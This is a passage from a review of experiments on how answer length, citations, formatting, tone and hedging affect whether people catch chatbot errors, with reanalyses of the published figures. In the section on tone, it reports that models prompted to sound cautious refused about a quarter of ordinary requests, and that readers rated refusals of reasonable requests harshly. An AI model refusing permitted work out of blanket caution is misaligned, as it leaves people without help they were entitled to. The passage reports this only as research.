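The planted errors were also unusual because catching one meant noticing that the conclusion did not follow from the analysis above it. Some participants did, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A chatbot's wrong answer is often consistent with its reasoning, so readers have no such switch to notice. The question "Is the LLM's response correct?" was also ambiguous, since someone who had checked the analysis and found it sound might reasonably say yes.

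The outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words, so even the longest was shorter than the average ChatGPT answer in Kabir and colleagues' sample, which was around 200 words. The experiment therefore can't show how well people detect errors in the long answers that chatbots often give. Friedman and colleagues had predicted the advantage for medium outputs, which makes it slightly more credible, but they conclude that length alone does not reliably improve performance.

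### Short answers can leave nothing to check

The shortest answer still probably isn't always the safest, because an answer without reasons gives a reader who doesn't know the subject nothing to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed this with maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

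People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, which is close to guessing. Another group also saw the model's full reasoning, the long working it writes before answering. They accepted 75% of the right answers and the same 54% of the wrong ones. A third group read an explanation that argued for the answer and accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones.

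Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning and explanations persuade people without informing them. But the full reasoning seems to have informed people, because it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones. By the same formula, sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.6. The one-sided explanation also raised sensitivity, to about 0.4, but it slightly raised acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, these estimates are rough, and a four-point difference in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance.

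The effect of the extra text may have depended on what people knew. On problems they said they could not solve, accuracy was 47% with the bare answer and 59% with the full reasoning. On problems whose answer they said they knew at once, it was 80% with the bare answer and 64% with the reasoning. The second comparison rests on few judgements, but the pattern is plausible because someone who knows the answer only has to compare it with the model's, and reading a long argument for a wrong answer may change their mind.

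Brevity can also hide gaps in an argument. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's step-by-step reasoning. When a step was missing, readers tended to assume it was too obvious to mention, and accepted the rest without asking whether the missing step was sound. People who agreed with the model's conclusion also noticed fewer errors in its reasoning.

For confidence, the evidence that longer answers are worse is stronger than the evidence that medium ones are best. Steyvers and colleagues collected about 7,000 judgements in their test of length and showed the same questions at every length, while Friedman and colleagues collected 360 judgements and tied each question to a single length. But higher confidence in all answers shows leniency, a greater readiness to accept any answer, right or wrong. For sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from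 wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues compared only their longest explanations with their briefest, so sensitivity could still peak at a medium length.

Both claims could be partly true. The first few sentences of an explanation may give the reader a reason to test or a step that doesn't follow, while later sentences may only repeat the point or add details that need checking themselves. If so, the right length depends on the question, the reader's knowledge and the time available. Cutting repetition should then make errors easier to find, while cutting the reasons could leave the reader with only the model's assertion to judge. No experiment described here has tested this by removing repetition and reasons separately from the same set of right and wrong answers.

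## Do formatting, citations and technical language hide errors?

Formatting, citations and technical vocabulary can make an answer look carefully prepared whether or not it is right. Most experiments on these features measure how credible people find an answer, or which of two answers they prefer. Only one of the experiments described here had readers judge whether each answer was correct and counted the wrong answers they accepted.

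We found no experiments that changed only an answer's bold text, lists or headings and counted how many errors people missed. Votes on chatbot comparison sites can show whether people prefer bold text, but not whether it makes them overlook mistakes. The closest experiment we found tested coloured highlights.

### Coloured highlights

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to mark the key facts in a question and then the places in the answer that used them. The marks appeared as coloured highlights. The researchers took 120 answers, half of them wrong, to arithmetic problems and questions about a passage, and made a plain copy of each by removing only the highlights. Sixty-three students judged ten answers each, either all highlighted or all plain, with up to two minutes per answer.

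| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79% | 28% | 1.39 | −0.11 | 62 seconds |
| Highlighted | 84% | 45% | 1.14 | −0.45 | 47 seconds |

Highlights raised the rate at which students accepted wrong answers by 17 percentage points. Calculated from the average rates, d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) suggest that students mainly became more willing to accept any answer, and also became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 17-point increase is about 2.6 standard errors if the two groups were about equal in size and the published spread is the standard deviation across students. Under the same assumptions, the increase in acceptance of right answers is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

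The students may have checked less because the highlights made it look as if the model had already done the checking. A highlight shows that a number came from the question, but not that the model used it correctly. A model can highlight the right price and quantity, then add them instead of multiplying. Unlike a heading or a bold phrase, these highlights carry some information, so the result may not apply to ordinary formatting.

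Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still make readers more accurate overall on real datasets, because models are usually right. At the rates in the table, that holds if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, readers would miss 17 more errors with highlights than without, but reject 51 fewer right answers.

### The same text in a different interface

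The design of the page around an answer may matter less. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people four short texts on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Each person saw all four in one interface, which looked like ChatGPT, Wikipedia or a plain page. Two texts were the openings of Wikipedia articles, and ChatGPT wrote the other two.

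The interface made no detectable difference to how competent, trustworthy, clear or engaging people found the texts. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three interfaces. Reading times and mistakes on comprehension questions were also similar. The study had enough participants to detect a fairly small effect, so these results are reasonable evidence that the interface had little influence on credibility in this setting.

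The study could not measure whether people missed errors, because the researchers had checked the ChatGPT texts and found no major mistakes. The topics were also uncontroversial, and most people rated the texts highly, so a familiar design had little room to raise the ratings.

Huschens and colleagues also found that people rated ChatGPT's texts as clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, but not as more competent or trustworthy. This suggests that ease of reading and a good first impression don't strongly affect credibility.

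In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) did find a difference when they told people where the text came from. They showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, identical information presented as either AI-generated or traditional search results. On average, people trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it. Huschens and colleagues relied on the look of the page to convey the source, which participants may have noticed less. A chatbot's neat design could also raise trust while its association with AI lowers it, so that the two effects cancel out.

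### Reading and listening

Reading an answer aloud removes its visual layout. *Same Words, Different Judgments* compared how people judge the same words as text and as speech. The researchers took 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each with two responses, and had a synthetic voice read the responses aloud. They assigned 94 people to either text or audio. Each person rated both responses to about 20 prompts on a scale of 1 to 100, so each response received about nine ratings in each mode. Listeners had to play each recording in full before they could replay it.

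Based on average ratings, readers and listeners preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. But people who received the answers in the same mode also often disagreed. For a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers repeatedly split each group in half at random. Two halves of the readers agreed on the better response about 54% of the time, and two halves of the listeners about 56%. The half-groups' averages are noisier because they include fewer raters, but 53% agreement alone is still weak evidence that audio changed people's preferences.

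Audio probably changed which response people preferred for some prompts, and a separate analysis gives better evidence of this. Switching to audio did not consistently favour one response over the other, but a statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when it allowed the effect of audio to vary by prompt.

Readers and listeners in the study disagreed most on three prompts, one of which asked for "an interesting fact about fishes". Readers preferred a response with three facts to a response with one, by 82 points to 48. Listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58, and one complained that the longer response "went off course". Across all the prompts, longer responses received higher ratings in both text and speech, but the effect was about 40% larger for text.

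Another prompt asked for a six-month story arc for professional wrestling. One response told a richer story but crowned its champion after three months and then broke off. Readers gave it 45 points and listeners gave it 90, while both groups gave the other response 73. Both groups noticed that the response broke off, but listeners missed that its timeline didn't match the request, perhaps because structure is harder to follow in 72 seconds of speech than on a page.

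The third case showed the opposite pattern. Someone wanted something light to watch, and the response made a reasonable recommendation but then continued with an invented piece of conversation. Readers rated this response 68 and the alternative 66, while listeners rated them 34 and 75. Listeners had to hear the invented text, which readers could skip.

These are the most extreme of 100 prompts, so chance has probably exaggerated the differences, and nobody in the study was asked whether a response was correct. Still, the cases suggest that visible structure could help readers notice a missing part or a broken sequence, but could also help them skim past other mistakes. A fair test of lists and headings would need to include both kinds of error.

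### Citations that few people check

Readers usually have to open a cited source to find out whether it supports the answer's claim, and if they don't, a false citation looks the same as a real one.

Li and Aral added reference links to some of their AI-generated search results. The links made people trust the results more and be more willing to share them. The effect was larger among people with less education. Li and Aral detected no difference in effect between valid links and links that were broken or made up.

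The random assignment and large sample make this strong evidence that links affect trust. But the answers, which came from Google's AI search feature, were the same whether the links were valid or not, so someone who trusted an answer with a broken link was not necessarily accepting a false claim. The experiment shows that even unreliable links increased people's trust, which would hide errors if wrong answers also came with links.

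In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

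Citations raised trust by 0.39 points on average, but random citations raised it by 0.27 points less than relevant ones, only about 0.13 points above answers with no citations. These effects are small compared with the variation in individual ratings, which was about 2.5 points. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The penalty for random citations is hard to explain because participants rarely checked the citations. They saw only a number in brackets until they moved the mouse over it to reveal the web address, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. If the whole penalty came from those answers, participants would have had to rate them almost three points lower. But the answers whose random citations they checked averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

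People who found an irrelevant citation may have distrusted later ones without checking them. About 42% of participants who saw citations checked at least one. Alternatively, the people who received random citations may have happened to be less trusting. The analysis treated all the ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are. For the same reason, the paper's conclusion that even random citations raise trust is weaker than it appears. Li and Aral's experiment is better evidence on that point.

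In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked citations trusted the answers less, either because they already had doubts or because of what they found. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search more clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, so clicking is not always a sign of suspicion.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from ordinary use. Over seven weeks, the researchers collected more than 12,000 votes comparing pairs of answers from chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim attached to it.

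Votes rose almost as much with the number of irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) as with the number of supporting ones (0.29). Read in the usual way, these coefficients mean that an answer with one standard deviation more of either type than its rival would win about 57% of the time, if the two were otherwise equal. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, so voters did not clearly penalise them.

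Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with more irrelevant citations may also make more claims, and voters may like it for that reason. The irrelevant citations were not all obvious mismatches either. In some, the source was on a related topic, or the claim differed from it only subtly, so a voter who opened the page could still have thought that it supported the answer. Like the experiments on trust, the votes show that poor citations often bring an answer the same benefit as good ones, but they don't show how many false claims those citations helped people to accept. (Sources may also help readers who do open them to catch errors, which is a separate question.)

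### Language mistakes and factual mistakes

Readers might be more suspicious of an answer written in clumsy language than of one written in correct language. *Style Over Substance* compared people's tolerance of language mistakes and factual ones. The researchers had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways, then edited the results by hand. Some answers contained planted factual errors, while others had none but imitated an English learner's spelling or grammar mistakes. Each of the six types came in versions of about 100 and 50 words, making 12 kinds of answer.

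The judges were 377 crowd workers in the United States, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess, with every rating starting at about 1,000. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, with a tie counting as half a win.

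| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
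| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated answers with several major errors slightly higher than ungrammatical answers, and higher by a wider margin than short, correct answers. Some of the errors were glaring. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

The experts' ratings only partly fit the paper's main finding, that judges prefer factual errors to bad grammar or brevity. The experts rated answers with several major errors below short correct answers and well below ungrammatical ones. But a single minor error lowered an answer's rating very little, and answers with one still rated higher than short correct answers. The experts judged only 200 pairs, about 33 for each kind of answer, so rating differences of less than 100 points could easily be due to chance.

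Both models rated ungrammatical answers below answers with several major errors, so replacing crowd workers with these models would not have removed the problem. The models are now old, but researchers still test for such weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses a benchmark that tests model judges for preferences for citations and attractive formatting.

The researchers also asked judges to compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, crowd workers rated short answers with several major errors almost the same as short correct ones (955 and 963), while experts rated them 787 and 1040. This suggests that the crowd workers missed many errors, or did not look for them, even when asked about accuracy.

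Experts also rated ungrammatical answers less accurate than correct ones (1076 against 1180), although the ungrammatical answers had no planted factual errors. Bad grammar could have made the facts seem doubtful, a reverse halo effect. But GPT-4 wrote each kind of answer separately, so their claims may also have differed.

The experiment can't show whether good grammar hides factual errors, because no answer had both language mistakes and planted factual ones. Testing that would require an experiment that compares fluent and clumsy versions of the same content.

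None of these experiments varied technical vocabulary. Specialist terms could work like unchecked citations, since they suggest knowledge that lay readers can't easily verify. But students in Oppenheimer's study thought less of an author who used needlessly long words, and an experiment on complex language, discussed with tone in the next section, found no effect.

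## Do confident, fluent and friendly tones hide errors?

A developer can change a chatbot's tone with a one-sentence instruction that users never see. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used such instructions to test whether assertive or complex wording affects how many errors people notice. They asked five models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One instruction was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic very well. Another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third was to use technical terms and long words, and a fourth was to use language suited to a child. The remaining outputs had no such instruction.

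The experiment covered 1,500 outputs. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended. Hosking and colleagues labelled about 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

The table shows how often each group found a factual error or an inconsistency, where the output changed or misrepresented something in the request. It excludes outputs in which the model refused to answer.

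| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

### Assertive wording

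By the researchers' labels, crowdworkers missed most factual errors in every condition except the cautious one, and they missed the most when the wording was assertive. For every 100 assertive outputs in which the researchers would have found a factual error, crowdworkers marked about nine, compared with 57 for cautious outputs. These figures may overstate how many errors crowdworkers caught, because some of the outputs they marked may have been correct.

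The inconsistencies show the same pattern. Crowdworkers marked them in assertive outputs only about an eighth as often as the researchers did. Ignorance of the subject is a poor explanation for this, because workers could check each summary against the news article on the same screen.

Lack of time probably contributed. The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but Hosking and colleagues paid 60p for checking a pair of outputs, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking both outputs for every type of error. With so little time, workers have to choose which claims to look up, and an assertive sentence may seem not to need checking.

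The researchers' labels are the weak point of the experiment. The researchers knew what they expected to find, and assertive writing is easy to recognise, so they may have looked harder for errors in it. They also labelled only about 60 outputs per instruction, if they divided the subset evenly, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be chance. The crowdworkers' labels are less vulnerable to this problem. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 7.1% of cautious outputs and 2.2% of assertive ones, which would be accurate only if the assertive outputs contained less than a third as many errors, whereas the researchers' labels suggest that they contained more.

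The instructions about tone also changed the content of the answers. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, gave a recipe when told to be assertive. When told to be cautious, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The cautious instruction raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter. Some of the difference in missed errors may therefore come from length.

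Steyvers and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the model's answer the same and changing only how sure it sounded. They also found that readers trusted confident wording more. Their experiment measured readers' confidence in the answers, while Hosking and colleagues measured missed errors but let the content vary. The two studies have different weaknesses but found effects in the same direction, as the confidence heuristic predicts, so assertiveness is the best-supported of the tones discussed here.

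It is harder to say how much of the effect is leniency, because Hosking and colleagues published how often crowdworkers marked errors, but not how often they marked errors in outputs that had none. Cautious wording may have helped workers find real errors, or it may just have made them suspicious of everything.

### Factual errors barely lower overall ratings

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested which errors matter to people who give a single overall score. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs, some written by humans, for ten types of error. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then used lasso regression, which estimates how much each type of error lowers the overall score and drops the types that add little to the prediction.

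Six types of error stayed in the model. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, much more than factual errors or inconsistencies did. The four types that dropped out, such as harmful content and bad grammar, were so rare that the experiment provides little evidence about them.

The regression relied on crowdworkers' labels, which were least reliable for factual errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, workers scored 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Unreliable labels make a regression underestimate an effect. If workers missed as many errors here as in the later experiment, most of the outputs with factual errors were labelled free of them. The result could mean that people care more about getting an answer than about getting a true one, or raters may care a good deal about the errors they notice but notice few. In either case, a false answer loses few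 points when such scores are used to judge a model.

The experiment also produced better evidence than Chaiken's studies of likable speakers for a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences judgments of others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some requests with answers to different requests. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though an irrelevant answer can still be true and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request.

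Assertive wording could hide errors by making the whole answer seem better. Outputs that one group rated as more assertive received higher quality scores from another group, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

### Complex and clumsy wording

Technical language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.4% of the complex outputs and 5.1% of the simple ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers found errors in somewhat fewer of the complex outputs (18.6% against 25.0%) and treated the difference as real, but it is roughly 11 outputs against 15 and could easily be chance.

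This is somewhat reassuring about jargon, at least for everyday subjects. The requests were for product descriptions, news summaries and household instructions, where a reader can often guess what a long word means. In medicine or law, a lay reader may be unable to judge a sentence that contains an unfamiliar term.

Fluency is different from simple wording, because a text can use simple words and still read badly. Hosking and colleagues had little to study on fluency, since crowdworkers found spelling or grammar mistakes in only about 1% of the outputs. Chatbots write smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so experimenters who want to test fluency have to make the writing worse on purpose. *Style Over Substance* did this by adding grammar mistakes to answers without planted factual errors. One of the experiments on friendliness may have made the writing worse by accident.

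### Warm and conversational chatbots

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes false health information more credible, as McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received a false answer in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One of the false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

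People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar think this style weakens what they call the negative machine heuristic, people's assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the answers. Some had no warning or button, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to press it before continuing, while for others it was optional, and nearly half of those with the choice pressed it. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate.

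Some people who chose to press the button may have already doubted the answer, so some of the button's apparent effect may come from their scepticism. The people who had to press it are a better test, because their doubts didn't decide whether they checked, but McVerry reports a single combined result for everyone who pressed a button. Still, the ineffective warning icon suggests that people need to see the result of a check, not just a reminder that the chatbot can be wrong.

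Every answer in the experiment was false, so people might have trusted a true answer more as well.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) compared neutral and friendly chatbot answers. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested the right answer to three of the questions and a wrong answer to the other three. About half of the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw versions that the same model had rewritten to include emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing offer to explore the topic further.

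This experiment kept the content nearly fixed and was fairly realistic. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. They earned ten pence for each question they answered.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's wrong answer (an increase of 0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.030). Its effect on right answers was almost the same (0.66), but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general. There is no sign of a special effect on errors, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers.

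The researchers' prediction was also about agreement in general, and the effect across right and wrong answers together was again not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The study is therefore suggestive evidence that warmth makes people more lenient, and it needs repeating with more people and more than six questions.

Yazan and colleagues call the effect indirect because warmth changed agreement with the chatbot without detectably changing participants' accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the chatbot was right half the time, and leniency toward it helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. Even on the questions the chatbot got wrong, accuracy is an imprecise measure of resistance, since a person who rejected its suggestion could still choose one of two other wrong options.

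Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people looked things up, which depended mostly on the person. 82 participants checked all six questions on ordinary websites, and 63 checked none. So the warm chatbot probably didn't get people to agree with it by discouraging searches. Yazan and colleagues suggest that it swayed people when their sources conflicted and they had to pick one.

They also argue that people didn't notice this influence, because only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust. Three of them thought it made the answers more trustworthy, and four saw it as a negative, including one who said the chatbot was often wrong despite its cheerfulness. But few people list every influence on a decision in an open-ended reply, so failing to mention warmth is weak evidence that they were unaware of its influence.

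The difference in tone was modest. On a seven-point scale, people rated the warm chatbot 5.7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly friendly. A colder chatbot might have produced a larger contrast.

### A polite chatbot that misled fewer people

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a polite tone made users less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers. They gave 196 students from a university and a military academy a quiz of 30 hard multiple-choice questions. Some students worked alone, and the others used a simulated chatbot with either a neutral or a polite tone. The chatbot gave the right answer to 21 questions and a plausible false one to nine. After each response, students rated the chatbot's expertise, the quality of the response and their trust in it. They then answered the question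 and immediately learned whether they were right.

Students with the polite chatbot chose its false answers less often than students with the neutral one did (p < 0.001). Pak and colleagues report rates of 0.20 for the polite chatbot and 0.25 for the neutral one, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 for right answers. In their signal detection analysis, they treat these rates as the shares of false and right answers that students accepted.

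The polite group can't have been right on 62% of the 21 questions with good advice and at most 80% of the nine with bad advice, because its overall score would then be no more than 67%, and it averaged 69%. Students are also unlikely to have scored close to 80% on questions where the chatbot misled them, since students working alone averaged 39% on the quiz.

The figures make sense if they are shares of all 30 questions, as a note in the paper suggests. In that case, students followed about 7.5 of the neutral chatbot's nine false answers (83%) and six of the polite one's nine (67%). The chatbots would then have misled students far more often than the published rates seem to imply, and politeness would have made a bigger difference.

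The next table uses those corrected rates for Pak and colleagues. For Yazan and colleagues, it uses the rates that their statistical models imply for a typical participant on a typical question. All the figures are approximate, and the overall level of agreement in Yazan and colleagues' experiment is especially uncertain.

| Study and tone | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
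|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, neutral | 75% | 35% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Yazan and colleagues, warm | 85% | 53% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Pak and colleagues, neutral | 91% | 83% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Pak and colleagues, polite | 89% | 67% | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Warmth made people readier to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but they could still tell the two apart about as well as before. Politeness made people stricter and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they rejected more false answers while accepting almost as many right ones.

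### Why the friendly chatbots had opposite effects

Pak and colleagues' polite chatbot was not warm or friendly in the ordinary sense. They asked an AI to add two politeness markers to each answer, meaning phrases that soften a possible slight to the reader, and to make the text less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry. The answers contained no emojis, compliments or offers of further help. The polite chatbot was therefore less conversational than the neutral one, which matters if a conversational style is what wins people over.

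The rewriting also seems to have made the answers clumsy. One question was who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The architect was Julia Morgan, but the false answer named an invented immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni. In the neutral version, the story of his secret commission and penniless death reads smoothly. The polite version has "With respect" before a sentence that contradicts nobody, and ends by saying that the new light on his role "warrants polite further inquiry". A reader might well pause at that last sentence, and calling for further inquiry is close to a hedge.

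Pak and colleagues think the polite answers attracted more attention. Students with the polite chatbot did find the quiz more mentally demanding, rating it 4.7 on average against 3.8 for the neutral chatbot, but awkward writing would explain that at least as well as politeness. If awkwardness is the reason, the experiment provides unintended evidence about fluency and resembles the Moses experiment. In the Moses experiment, though, the hard-to-read print also made students miss some right answers, which the polite wording hardly did. A hint of doubt at the end of some false answers would explain this difference better than awkwardness does, though one published example isn't enough to establish how common such hints were.

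The other explanation Pak and colleagues discuss, from earlier research on automated systems, is that a neutral tone may seem slightly rude, make users less sure of their own abilities and so lead them to rely on the machine. Their data do little to support this. Students rated their own knowledge about the same with both chatbots (2.7), and their trust in the two did not differ significantly.

Feedback may also matter. Pak and colleagues' students found out after every question whether they were right, so they could learn that the chatbot made mistakes. Participants in the other two experiments got no such feedback while they were answering. Feedback can't explain the difference between the polite and neutral groups, because both received it, but it could explain why friendliness has less effect in one setting than another. A friendly chatbot may lose its advantage once people have seen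 it make several mistakes.

The experiments also measured different things. Liao and Sundar's main result is about credibility, while the other two experiments recorded which answer people chose. In Pak and colleagues' experiment, the polite chatbot's false answers misled fewer students although trust in it was not significantly lower, so a credibility rating would not have shown the effect.

Yazan and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. In a 2025 study, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse. In a 2024 study, warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, but did make it seem less risky. Overall, the evidence tends to suggest that a warm, chatty style makes people more lenient. Pak and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust the broad label "friendly", but only weak evidence that courtesy protects users. An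 experimenter could separate the explanations by writing neutral, warm and politely formal versions of each answer, having other people confirm that all three read equally well, and giving feedback to only half of the participants.

### Hedged wording

If assertive wording hides errors, people might notice more of a chatbot's errors when it admits doubt. Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests they do, since crowdworkers' labels came closest to the researchers' when the outputs were cautious. But the models were cautious about everything, even requests they could have met, and almost a quarter of the outputs were refusals.

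Hedging every answer can make readers stricter, but it doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. Hedges that appear more often on wrong answers can do both, even if readers respond to them in the crudest way.

Suppose readers accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when the wording is confident, but 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when it is hedged. Hedging then mostly makes readers less willing to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Now suppose a model hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. Its hedges then separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the models' internal confidence did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. The last two columns assume 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong.

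| When the model hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Errors missed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 60 | 90 |
| Always | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 40 | 180 |
| On 60% of wrong and 25% of right answers | 87.5% | 48% | 1.20 | 48 | 113 |

Selective hedging prevents 12 of the 60 missed errors but causes about 23 needless rejections. Hedging everything prevents 20 missed errors but causes 90 needless rejections. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar benefit when they reanalysed confidence-matched wording.

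In the example, readers respond to a hedge in the same way however often they see one. In practice, they may learn to ignore hedges from a chatbot that hedges constantly, or come to treat an answer without a hedge as guaranteed to be correct. The second reaction would lead them to miss more errors, because the model states 40% of its wrong answers with confidence. If readers accepted 80% of those instead of 60%, they would miss 56 errors, and most of the benefit would be gone.

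Hedges might also help by prompting people to check other sources. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues varied how an AI expressed uncertainty about medical questions and let people look up the answers. Those who searched agreed less blindly with the AI and were more accurate. But people with access to the AI searched less and were less accurate overall than people without it. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, but it suggests that simply having an answer discourages people from looking further, and a hedge would have to counteract that.

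## How much does presentation sway preference data?

Preference data contains far more human judgements than any experiment on length or tone. *compar:IA* reports that the French government's public comparison site of the same name had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors type any question, read answers from two AI models side by side, and pick one. They need no account, receive no payment and learn the models' names only after voting.

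With so many votes, researchers can estimate how much more often long or heavily formatted answers win.

### From votes to rankings

Comparison sites usually turn votes into rankings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a number for its strength. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B)

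Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts any number x into a probability. If two AI systems have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives A a 62% chance, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. A computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the votes, so the statistical model can rank two systems that were never compared directly if both were compared with the same other systems. Sites usually multiply the strengths by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale used in chess.

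Style control adds the differences in presentation between the two answers:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ × style difference)

A style difference might be how much longer A's answer is than B's. Its weight, γ, is the boost that a difference of that size gives to A's chances, and Σ adds up the boosts from all the features.

Suppose A and B are equally good, but A uses more bold text and wins 54% of the votes between them. The basic Bradley–Terry model would rate A as stronger. Style control can attribute A's lead to bold text instead, because no AI model uses the same amount of bold in every answer. If models tend to win more often when they use more bold than usual, γ rises, and the estimated strength of a model that always uses a lot of bold falls.

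*Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to Chatbot Arena, then run by the research group LMSYS. The group wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. It measured length, headings, bold text and lists. It divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so that 20 extra tokens would count for more when the answers were short.

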